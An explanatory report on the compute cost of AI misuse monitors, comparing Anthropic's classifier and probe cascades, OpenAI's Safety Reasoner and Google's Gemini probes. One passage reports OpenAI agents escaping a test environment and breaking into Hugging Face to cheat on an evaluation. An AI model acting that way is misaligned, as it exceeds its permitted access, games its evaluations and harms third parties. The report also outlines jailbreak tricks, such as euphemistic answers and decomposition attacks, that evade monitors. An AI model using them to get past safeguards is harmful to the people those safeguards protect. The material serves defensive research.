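# What it costs AI providers to monitor for misuse, and how they decide how much to spend

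## What counts as the cost of monitoring?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large language models, programs that read text and continue it. Customers use them as chatbots, coding assistants and, increasingly, agents that carry out long tasks by operating other software. Some customers want help with things the providers forbid, such as making weapons or breaking into computer systems. Training a model to refuse stops part of this, but people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the training. So providers also run monitors, additional software that scans the traffic and flags or blocks what looks like misuse.

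A monitor is often a language model too, and it needs the same kind of chips as the product. Most published figures therefore give its cost as a percentage of the cost of running the product, and they are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how a provider runs a model.

### How a provider serves a model

Models read and write in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. They answer a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the prompt, and the chips can work on all its tokens in parallel because they are already there. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

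Decode uses chips inefficiently. At every step, the hardware has to fetch the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set in training, from memory, and with a single user it does very little arithmetic on them before it must fetch them again. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates that one Google chip must process about 240 tokens at once before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. A single prompt of ordinary length supplies that many, but during decode each request supplies only one token at a time. The provider therefore has to process about 240 requests together, which is hard to do without delaying some of them.

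Price lists follow the same pattern. In December 2026 Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Opus 5.5, one of its larger models, at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, and its other models had the same one-to-five ratio. Reading can still make up most of the bill. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first paper on its current family of monitors, reports that a sample of 1,000 exchanges from the Claude.ai chatbot had an average input of about 19,300 tokens and an average answer of about 600. At a one-to-five price ratio, the input accounts for about 86 percent of the charge.

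Inputs run so long partly because a chat sends its whole history back to the model at every turn. The model has already processed most of that text. For each token, it computed a set of numbers that it uses when processing later tokens, and if the provider saves those numbers, the model doesn't have to process the old text again. This is called prompt caching. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text on most models and a fortieth on its newest. But the saved numbers take up a lot of memory. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) puts the total at roughly 40 gigabytes for a 128,000-token prompt on a model with 70 billion parameters, which is half the memory of a standard Nvidia H100 chip. Anthropic charges extra for writing to the cache and sells storage there for five minutes or an hour.

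### List price and the provider's own cost

All of those are prices that customers pay. A provider's serving cost, which is what it spends on computing to answer requests, can be far lower, and few companies publish it.

In March 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek put its serving cost for one day at $87,072, assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour, and said the same traffic would bring in $562,027 at list price. Its actual revenue was substantially lower, according to The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*. Caching explains part of the low cost. According to The Decoder, 56.3 percent of the input that day came from the cache.

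Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares reports actual revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, and $2.38 billion spent on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the gross margin, the share of revenue left after serving costs, at 85 percent. A year earlier it was 12 percent.

A provider that monitors its own traffic pays its own cost for the chips, not the public list price for the model. Comparing the monitor's list price with the provider's serving cost therefore makes monitoring look several times more expensive than it is.

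### The kinds of monitor, from cheap to dear

While a model processes a token, each of its layers produces thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This takes little extra computation because the served model has already produced the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic paper, counts about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter, passing the same token through a separate model of 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many. Gemma itself needs 54 billion, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of one percent to its computation.

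The next step up is that separate model, an external classifier, which cannot reuse another model's activations and has to read the conversation itself. Its output is usually just a score, so nearly all its cost comes from reading. Developers can choose how much it reads. Anthropic used to run one classifier on the prompt and another on the answer. Attackers got past the second by having the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which looks innocent without the prompt. An exchange classifier judges the answer together with the prompt that led to it.

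A large model that reasons about a written policy costs even more. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and then gives a verdict. Staff can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. But the written reasoning consists of output tokens, which are more expensive than input tokens, and Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, estimate that step-by-step reasoning makes a monitor's output ten to a hundred times longer. The extra spending does not always improve accuracy. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better.

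A provider can also store transcripts and have a model read them afterwards. This is cheaper per token than live monitoring because nobody is waiting for the result (Anthropic sells such batch work to customers at half price). It still sits higher on the scale because a later review usually covers whole sessions and the text has to be stored. It also comes too late to prevent some harms. Pramod and colleagues note, for example, that nobody can recall stolen data. Human reviewers are the last resort and the scarcest, and their capacity limits how much the software can usefully flag.

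Running the dear monitors on all traffic would be wasteful when nearly all of it is harmless. The usual answer is a cascade, in which a cheap monitor reads everything and passes only suspicious cases to a better one. The idea is older than chatbots; *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 system for recognizing objects in images. If the first stage costs *a* per token, the second costs *b*, and the first passes on a share *e* of the traffic (the escalation rate), the whole costs

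*a* + *e* × *b*.

In one Anthropic design, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and escalated about 10 percent of traffic to it. Together they cost about 43 percent (0.33 + 0.10) of what running the second on everything would, and the first accounted for 77 percent of that bill. When so little traffic is escalated, only a cheaper first stage can save much more, which is why there is interest in probes. But as *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, points out, the second classifier checks only what the first flags, so anything the first misses goes through.

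### Misuse that no single message shows

Suppose a school gives its pupils a chatbot that is allowed to explain things but not to write their essays. A pupil asks it why the Roman Republic fell, then asks for a good opening sentence on the subject, a short account of the first cause, another of the second, and a conclusion. A teacher who looked at any one of these requests would allow it, but the answers together make up an essay.

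Researchers call the harmful version a decomposition attack. Pramod and colleagues built a test set of these attacks, splitting each forbidden task into three to thirteen innocuous-looking requests to an agent. With the monitors set to flag at most 10 percent of harmless transcripts, one that saw only the agent's current message caught 78 percent of the harmful transcripts, and one that saw the whole conversation so far caught 96 percent. The single-message figure is higher than the essay example would suggest because an agent working toward a harmful goal often does something incriminating along the way. Both figures need some caution because one model wrote all the transcripts and no commercial service could tolerate flagging a tenth of its harmless sessions. The gap between the two monitors at a realistic false-alarm rate is unknown.

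An attacker can also spread an attack over several sessions, accounts or agents, so that no single transcript contains all of it. Detecting this requires history-aware monitoring, which assesses a message alongside earlier messages, sessions or linked accounts. The provider then has to process more text and store the history.

### Overhead, and a percentage of what

The standard measure is monitoring overhead:

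monitoring overhead = computing used by monitors ÷ computing needed to serve the same traffic without them

Overhead is measured against serving without the monitors, so it is slightly higher than their share of the combined total. If monitors use 10 units for every 100 used for serving, the overhead is 10 percent and their share of the total is 9.1 percent.

Which model is being monitored matters more. Anthropic recommends its small Claude Haiku 5.5 for classification and charges $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. At that price, the same monitor, reading every input token once, would add 2.5 percent to the input price of Opus 5.5, 5 percent to that of the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5, and 100 percent to that of Haiku itself.

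These are ratios of list prices, as is the 23.7 percent overhead in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A ratio of list prices matches the ratio of actual costs only if the company marks up its small and large models by the same factor, which outsiders cannot check.

The bigger trap is the denominator. Take an invented provider that spends $20 million a year on computing for monitors:

| Compared with | Yearly amount | Monitoring as a percentage |
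|---|---|---|
| Serving computing, without monitors | $200 million | 10% |
| All computing, including training and research | $800 million | 2.5% |
| Revenue | $1 billion | 2% |

People can accurately describe the same $20 million using the first row to argue that monitoring is a heavy burden, or the last row to argue that the company spends too little on it.

At real companies the rows can be even further apart. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure for all purposes in the first half of 2026. The $2.38 billion it spent on serving was 27 percent of that total and 15 percent of revenue, so a 10 percent overhead on serving would be 2.7 percent of computing and 1.5 percent of revenue. In the first half of 2025, when serving took up most of the company's revenue, the same overhead would have been nearly 9 percent of revenue. It is also unclear what counts as serving. Tom's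 Hardware estimates that free use of Claude took up to $640 million more in computing, which the $2.38 billion excludes, and free users need to be monitored too. OpenAI's statement that safety reasoning has taken up to 16 percent of "total compute" in some launches is hard to interpret because the meaning of the percentage depends on what "total compute" includes.

### What a computing figure leaves out

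Overhead includes only computing. It leaves out the cost of storing and securing transcripts, and of the people who write the policies, assemble the training data, attack the system to find weaknesses and review what it flags. Anthropic paid outside testers $95,000 to test an early version of its classifiers, and it estimates that they spent about 4,700 hours on the work.

Delay is missing as well. If a monitor must approve an answer before the user sees it, the user has to wait for both the answer and the check. An exchange classifier can shorten the wait by checking the answer in batches as the model writes it. OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning monitor asynchronously, so the answer goes out at once and the company steps in afterwards if it finds something wrong. Checking afterwards may take the same amount of computing, but the user may already have read the harmful text.

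Refusing harmless requests is also a cost of monitoring. The share of harmless traffic that a monitor flags is its false-positive rate, and a provider can nearly always catch more misuse by tolerating a higher one. The prototype that Anthropic's paid testers attacked held up well against jailbreaks but refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product whatever its computing overhead. A production system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on live traffic in December 2025 would have refused 0.05 percent, or 5,000 requests in every 10 million. A provider could cut the computing overhead to almost nothing by dropping the second stage of its cascade and letting the probe block requests alone. But Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did, so chemists and biologists would have more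 of their harmless questions refused.

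## How did Anthropic's reported overhead fall from 23.7 percent to about 1 percent?

Anthropic put the overhead of its misuse classifiers at 23.7 percent in January 2025 and that of their successors at about 1 percent a year later. Most of the reduction came from using a probe to screen the traffic, so that an external classifier needs to read only about one exchange in eighteen. Newer classifier models and better software accounted for much of the rest. The two figures give only a rough idea of how much cheaper monitoring became, because the first is for a mid-sized model, the second is for one with five times the list price, and Anthropic does not seem to have calculated them in the same way.

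### The January 2025 system

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* ran two classifiers on all traffic, one for prompts and one for answers. After each token the model wrote, the answer classifier estimated the probability that the finished answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

Anthropic trained both classifiers on artificial examples. Staff listed forbidden and permitted topics in plain English (the "constitution" of the title), and a language model wrote prompts and answers on each topic. Software then translated them, reworded them or put them into the form of known jailbreaks. When the team left out the permitted topics, the classifiers caught far fewer jailbreaks, probably because they could no longer tell a chemistry lesson from a weapons recipe well enough to keep false alarms down.

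The finished classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic's announcement of the paper. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

However, the 0.38-point figure is for classifiers that looked only for chemical weapons. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74 percent of Claude.ai traffic. Even the chemical-only classifiers flagged 26 percent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, so a working chemist would have noticed them far more than the average user.

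### How Anthropic calculated the 23.7 percent

Anthropic did not measure the load on its chips. It took the average lengths of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges and multiplied them by its own public prices. The classifiers were retrained copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model whose price the company had cut to $0.80 per million input tokens in December 2024, as Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock* records. The served model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and Anthropic's October 2025 price list still had it at those prices. For 1,000 average exchanges, the sum goes like this:

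| | Tokens per exchange | Price per million | Cost of 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet reads the prompt | 19,323 | $3.00 | $57.97 |
| Sonnet writes the answer | 607 | $15.00 | $9.11 |
| Input classifier reads the prompt | 19,323 | $0.80 | $15.46 |
| Output classifier reads the answer | 607 | $0.80 | $0.49 |

The classifiers add $15.95 to a bill of $67.08, an increase of 23.8 percent, which matches the published 23.7 percent within rounding. About 97 percent of the classifiers' cost comes from reading prompts.

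The published 23.7 percent overhead therefore mostly reflects the ratio of two list prices. Haiku's input price was 26.7 percent of Sonnet's, and the overhead is slightly lower because the cost of using Sonnet also includes generating the answer, which the classifier only reads.

The overhead percentage can change even if the monitoring doesn't. Amazon's cloud service sold a faster version of the same Haiku for $1 per million input tokens, and at that price the overhead would be 29.7 percent. Caching has a larger effect. The calculation uses the full price for every prompt token, cached or not. If both models had a cache that supplied nine tenths of each prompt at a tenth of the normal price, the overhead would fall to about 17 percent. It would rise to about 79 percent if only Sonnet had such a cache and the classifier had to read the history afresh.

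The same arithmetic gives a rough overhead for the designs that Anthropic had already rejected. The prototype that its paid testers attacked used one Sonnet model to guard another, which works out to an overhead of about 89 percent. If the guarding model had written out its reasoning before each verdict, it would have cost as much as the model it was guarding. Switching to a smaller classifier therefore saved more percentage points than everything Anthropic did afterwards.

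### Reusing the served model's own computation

An external classifier repeats work that the served model has already done. Later in 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested how much of this work a monitor could reuse (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). They monitored only prompts, which contain most of the tokens, and only for requests about biological weapons.

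They built three probes. The first averaged the activations over the whole prompt, so it could miss a short harmful passage in a long harmless text. The second scored every token and used the highest value reached by a running average of the scores. The third added a question at the end of the prompt asking whether the text was harmful, and used the activations at the end of that question. The third probe takes more compute because the served model also has to process the question.

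Anthropic also tried a method between a probe and a full classifier. It copied the served model's last layer and retrained only the copy to classify prompts. The copy uses the output of the earlier layers, which the served model computes anyway, so only the copied layer adds computation.

For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary external classifiers of several sizes, all from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The test set had about 4,000 artificial attacks and 2,500 prompts from human testers. They scored each monitor based on how many of these it caught while flagging between 0.1 and 10 percent of harmless prompts.

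| Monitor | Cost, as % of the served model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over the prompt | 0.1 | Worse than the smallest external classifier |
| Probe, running average | 0.1 | Between external classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe, added question | 3 | About the same as the running average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 | About equal to an external classifier costing 25% |

The overhead figures for the retrained layer and the two probes with the lowest overhead are illustrative, because the real ones would reveal details of Anthropic's models. A single retrained layer matched the performance of a classifier with 25 percent overhead, which is roughly what Anthropic had described in January. By the illustrative figures, the layer added about a sixth as much overhead. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement.

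Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then used each monitor as the first stage of a cascade, with a classifier as large as the served model as the second stage. The best combinations cost less than a tenth as much as the large classifier alone, with no significant loss of accuracy. Some were slightly more accurate than the large classifier, because the two stages made different mistakes and the first removed some of the second's false alarms.

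The best first stage depended on the budget. With a budget of 5 percent of serving cost, the retrained layer uses 4.25 percentage points and leaves enough for the second stage to read 0.75 percent of traffic, while a probe leaves enough to read 4.9 percent. Below that budget, the running-average probe was the better choice, even though it was the weaker detector.

Nobody had yet attacked these monitors directly. The test set included prompts from human testers, but they had been trying to beat other classifiers on other models and did not know the probes existed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues wrote that the monitors would need to be tested against direct attacks before any real use, and the next paper reported such tests.

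### One classifier for the prompt and the answer

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems in a paper that later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They set the cost of the old design, which used separate input and output classifiers, at 100.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
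| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

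The first change, to a single exchange classifier, made monitoring 50 percent more expensive because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers, a job that a smaller model had done before. Testers had beaten the old design by having the model disguise its answer or by scattering a request through a long harmless text. (Both tricks make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's GPQA score fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one such attack and to 32 percent under another.) The new classifier, again a retrained Haiku 3.5, roughly halved the rate at which testers found vulnerabilities.

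That explanation doesn't fit the 2025 figures. In the sample of 1,000 exchanges, the answers were about 3 percent as long as the prompts. Reading them with Haiku should therefore have added about 3 percent, even if the old output classifier had cost nothing. The two papers appear to measure cost differently. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the token counts behind their table, but they may have assumed that most of each prompt came from a cache, which would make the answers a much larger part of the bill.

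### The cascade, and a saving that list prices hide

The next system brought the cost down from 150 to 27.8. A new, small exchange classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10 percent of it to a larger one, a retrained Claude Haiku 4.5. The small classifier could be crude because its false alarms led only to a check by the larger one, so the team set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

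The first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second on the same traffic, so by the cascade formula, *a* + *e* × *b*, it accounts for 77 percent of the total. The second stage accounts for the other 23 percent of the 27.8 units, or 6.4 units, for reading a tenth of the traffic. Running it on all traffic would take about 64 units, a figure Cunningham and colleagues leave out. The old exchange classifier took 150 units to do that job, so the new generation of classifier reduced compute by a factor of about 2.3, and the cascade reduced it by another factor of 2.3. Cunningham and colleagues credit the new classifier with a threefold saving, which doesn't quite match their other figures. On either account, at least half of the improvement at this step came from a newer model and better software for running it.

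Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens and Haiku 3.5 cost $0.80, so an outsider applying the 2025 paper's method to these list prices would have concluded that the new classifier was 25 percent more expensive, when it was actually cheaper.

### A probe takes over the first stage

With 77 percent of the bill going to the first stage, the obvious thing to replace was the first stage. (Google DeepMind has developed probes for its Gemini models too.)

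A probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small external classifier needs 8 billion. In the cascade formula, *a* therefore falls to about 0.005 percent of *b*, and the system's total computation is approximately *e* × *b*.

Training such a probe is harder than running it. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If an exchange starts harmless and turns harmful halfway through, it is labeled "harmful", and an ordinary training method would teach the probe to score the harmless beginning as harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger it, and they gave the most weight in training to the tokens with the highest harm scores, so that the probe could still score a harmless beginning as harmless. Each change helped on its own,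 and the two together worked best.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. It let fewer attacks through than the small classifier it was meant to replace, and almost as few as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5. It also tended to make different mistakes from the external classifiers, so the production system combines their scores. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score is a weighted average, 55 percent from the probe and 45 percent from the Haiku 4.5 classifier.

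In December 2025 the team tested this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, alongside the existing safeguards. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic. Out of 10,000 requests, about 550 would go to the second stage and the system would refuse 5. Nearly all the escalated requests are harmless, and the users who sent them may wait a little longer for an answer.

Reading all traffic would take 64 units, so reading 5.5 percent of it takes 3.5, which matches the table. Going from 27.8 to 3.5 units saved 24.3, of which 21.4 came from dropping the external first stage and 2.9 from the lower escalation rate.

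From here on, cost depends almost entirely on how much the probe escalates to the classifier. In laboratory tests, the probe and classifier together outperformed the Haiku 4.5 classifier alone at a hundredth of its cost, which implies that the probe escalated about 1 percent. On live traffic, the probe escalated more than five times as much, and the combination cost one-eighteenth as much as the classifier alone.

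### Whether the cheaper system protects as well

Testers found 0.019 vulnerabilities per thousand queries in the old design, about 0.009 in both the exchange classifier and the cascade, and 0.005 in the production system. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the system with the lowest overhead is also the strongest.

The counts are too small to support that. At the old design's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. If the production system were only as strong as the exchange classifier, they would find one or none about half the time.

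The tests also differed. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and showed testers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made attacks easier to develop, so the new systems faced a harder test. The underlying model also varied, although the team argues that it matters far less than the classifiers.

Other evidence is mixed. The January 2025 classifiers withstood five days of a public challenge before four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on every question. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found no universal jailbreak. They found none for the cascade at first either, but experts working outside the reward program later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Those experts may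 simply not have tested the production system yet. It is reasonable to think that the production system protects about as well as the systems with higher overhead, but it is too early to say that it protects better.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 percent in the January 2025 paper to 0.05 percent, but the choice of baseline makes the improvement look larger. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073 percent of live traffic, and the two systems in between refused less than 0.04 percent. Going from the cascade to the probe cut monitoring overhead by a factor of eight and, if the traffic was comparable, raised refusals by about 40 percent. That is between one and two extra refusals per 10,000 requests, an increase most providers would gladly accept for that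 saving.

### From 3.5 units to 1 percent

It is tempting to link the two papers. If the old design added 23.7 percent and the new system costs 3.5 percent as much, the new overhead should be

23.7% × 3.5% = 0.83%.

Anthropic says roughly 1 percent, so the chain seems to hold. Some of that agreement is luck, because several things changed between the links:

| Figure | Classifier | Served model |
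|---|---|---|
| 23.7% overhead | Two copies of Haiku 3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Relative cost of 100 | Haiku 3.5 and a smaller model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Relative cost of 3.5 | Probe and Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| About 1% overhead | The same production system | Claude Opus 4 |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's reported figure of about 1 percent. Opus 4 cost $15 per million input tokens, five times as much as any of the Sonnets. By the 2025 paper's method, the original classifiers would have added only 4.8 percent to the price of serving Opus 4. Taking 3.5 percent of that gives 0.17 percent, about a sixth of what Anthropic reports.

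The overhead can also be estimated directly from list prices. If Haiku 4.5 reads 5.5 percent of exchanges, at the average length in the 2025 sample, it adds 1.6 percent to the price of Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 percent to the price of Opus 4. Anthropic's own figure for Opus is about three times this estimate, so Anthropic presumably used internal costs, or traffic with a different mix of prompts and answers. If Opus costs five times as much to serve as Sonnet, an overhead of 1 percent on Opus would be 5 percent on Sonnet for similar traffic.

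The remaining overhead could therefore be anywhere from a few tenths of a percent to about 5 percent, depending on the served model and the method of counting. The relative saving, about 29-fold compared with the old design, is more certain because all four figures in the 2026 table come from one team and one comparison. The "40x" in the paper's abstract is measured against the exchange classifier, which has the highest overhead of the four.

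### What the 1 percent pays for

All of these figures come from classifiers that check for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and ordinary users seldom write anything resembling a request for help with these. Adding a subject to the list need not increase the overhead by itself, since a classifier processes the same tokens however many kinds of harm it checks for. But a wider list may cause the probe to escalate more often. If the escalation rate rose to 20 percent, the same second stage would use 12.8 units, nearly four times as much as the production system.

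Cybersecurity is a likely cause of such an increase, because much legitimate programming looks like preparation for an attack. Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to cybersecurity. Those on Claude Fable 5, a larger model from 2026, also cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Claude Opus 5 uses the same probe followed by a second model for cybersecurity, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports that the checks extend to files, search results, connected tools and anything else the model reads.

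More harmless requests get flagged as a result. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a newer classifier flags more of them during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges a similar problem in biology and defends the tradeoff because misuse there could be catastrophic. Flagged requests to Fable 5 now go to a less capable model instead of being refused, which makes false alarms less annoying. The 1 percent overhead and the 0.05 percent refusal rate predate these classifiers and shouldn't be applied to them.

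Computing figures also leave out some of the work. A probe depends on the activations of one particular model, so Anthropic has to train a new probe for each model it releases. Staff also have to test the software around the classifiers. During the 2025 tests, a bug let through up to 128 more tokens of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it, and one tester's report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found the cause.

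Finally, the system judges one conversation at a time. In the laboratory comparison of probes and classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues cut the test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, about the length of an average Claude.ai prompt in the 2025 sample. An agent's session can run far longer. Attacks spread over several conversations or accounts require monitoring that takes earlier activity into account, and neither the 23.7 percent nor the 1 percent figure includes that monitoring.

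## What have other companies and researchers reported?

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that one of its monitors had used up to 16 percent of "total compute" in some recent launches. That figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 1 percent because the two companies measured different things, as did most others who have published a figure. The closest match to Anthropic's number comes from Google, whose tests imply an overhead of about 2 percent on one of its cheaper Gemini models. The remaining figures are mostly useful for explaining why some monitors cost so much more than others.

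### OpenAI's 16 percent

The monitor is Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard. Like that model, it reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then sorts the model's answers into detailed categories that determine how the system responds. OpenAI names GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent among the systems with these layered safeguards. For images and for videos made with Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks the output step by step and blocks unsafe material in real time.

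The first arrangement is a cascade like Anthropic's, but its first stage looks for a topic rather than for harm. A classifier that looks for biology should pass on even a student's harmless question about cell division. The escalation rate therefore can't fall much below the share of traffic that concerns the topic, which makes the cascade cheap for a rare topic but expensive for one that comes up in homework every day.

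OpenAI did not disclose which launches reached 16 percent. They plausibly included image and video products, since checking an output at several steps takes more compute than checking it once. The figure is a maximum and may apply only to the period just after a launch. OpenAI often starts with strict policies and a relatively large amount of compute for Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks in practice. Compute use presumably falls after that, but the announcement gives no later figure.

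Then there is the phrase "total compute", which could mean at least three things:

| Meaning of "total compute" | Overhead on serving |
|---|---|
| Serving the product, without monitors | 16% |
| Serving the product, with monitors | 19% |
| All of OpenAI's computing | 59% or more |

The last row assumes that serving takes up 27 percent of OpenAI's computing, the same share as at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. That reading is unlikely because OpenAI was writing about particular launches. The middle row fits the wording best. If safety reasoning takes 16 units out of 100, the other 84 are for everything else, and 16 ÷ 84 is 19 percent.

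An overhead of 19 percent would mean that Safety Reasoner reviewed about 19 percent of exchanges if it cost as much per exchange as the model it was monitoring, or 38 percent if it cost half as much. Either is several times the 5.5 percent that Anthropic's probe escalated on live traffic. OpenAI's figure may also exclude the cost of the small classifiers, because it is for "safety reasoning" and they aren't reasoning models.

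### What the reasoning buys

OpenAI accepts this expense so that it can change its policies quickly. Its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the accuracy of Safety Reasoner, the two open models and some general-purpose models. In the hardest test, a model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it applied all of them correctly. The other two tests used public collections of labeled messages and measured F1, which combines the share of harmful content that a model flags with the share of flagged content that is harmful.

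| Model | Every policy right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training to apply policies | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Training made much more difference than size. Teaching the 20-billion-parameter model to apply policies raised its score on the hardest test by 11.5 points, while moving from that model to the 120-billion-parameter version added 2.7 points on that test and nothing on the other two. A provider pays for training once, but a larger model costs more for every token it processes. A provider with ordinary policies would have little reason to run the larger model.

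The results don't show whether reasoning is worth the expense, because they include no conventional classifier for comparison. Even Safety Reasoner got every policy right only about half the time, although the test is unusually strict.

How much the written reasoning adds to the cost of monitoring depends on the length of the exchange. Suppose a monitor writes 300 tokens before each verdict, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. The reasoning then costs as much as reading 1,500 tokens. That is more than the cost of reading a short chat of 1,000 tokens, but it adds less than 8 percent to the cost of reading an exchange of about 19,900 tokens, the average in Anthropic's 2025 sample. The monitor must also read the policy each time, but prompt caching can make this cheap because the text doesn't change.

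### Monitoring that is not about customers

OpenAI has widened its monitoring since it published the 16 percent figure. In July 2026, hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that it now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, inside and outside the company.

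BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's internal monitoring system as having three layers. Probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's activations, reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the entire transcript and decide whether a person should step in. OpenAI applies the system to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its most advanced models, to their evaluations, and to its staff's use of its coding agent, Codex.

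When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their closed test environment. In the real incident, the agents reached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after escaping. In September, a model reached the internet during training. The system caught it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

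The design resembles a misuse cascade with a third stage, but its costs should be counted separately from those of misuse monitoring. A provider that monitors its own training runs uses compute to check traffic that no customer pays for. If OpenAI published a new percentage of "total compute" that included this work, the figure could rise even if the company spent no more on monitoring its customers.

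### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* is about requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with language models that had instructions to look for such requests. All the monitors read only the prompt. A probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, and its accuracy was not far behind:

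| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google's chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | 14.1% | 6.7% | 25.5% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 55.4% |
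| Conversations that turn harmful | 13.5% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 10.6% |
| Attacks that a model rewrote as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% | 41.8% |
| **Weighted error** | 2.04% | 2.64% | 3.71% |

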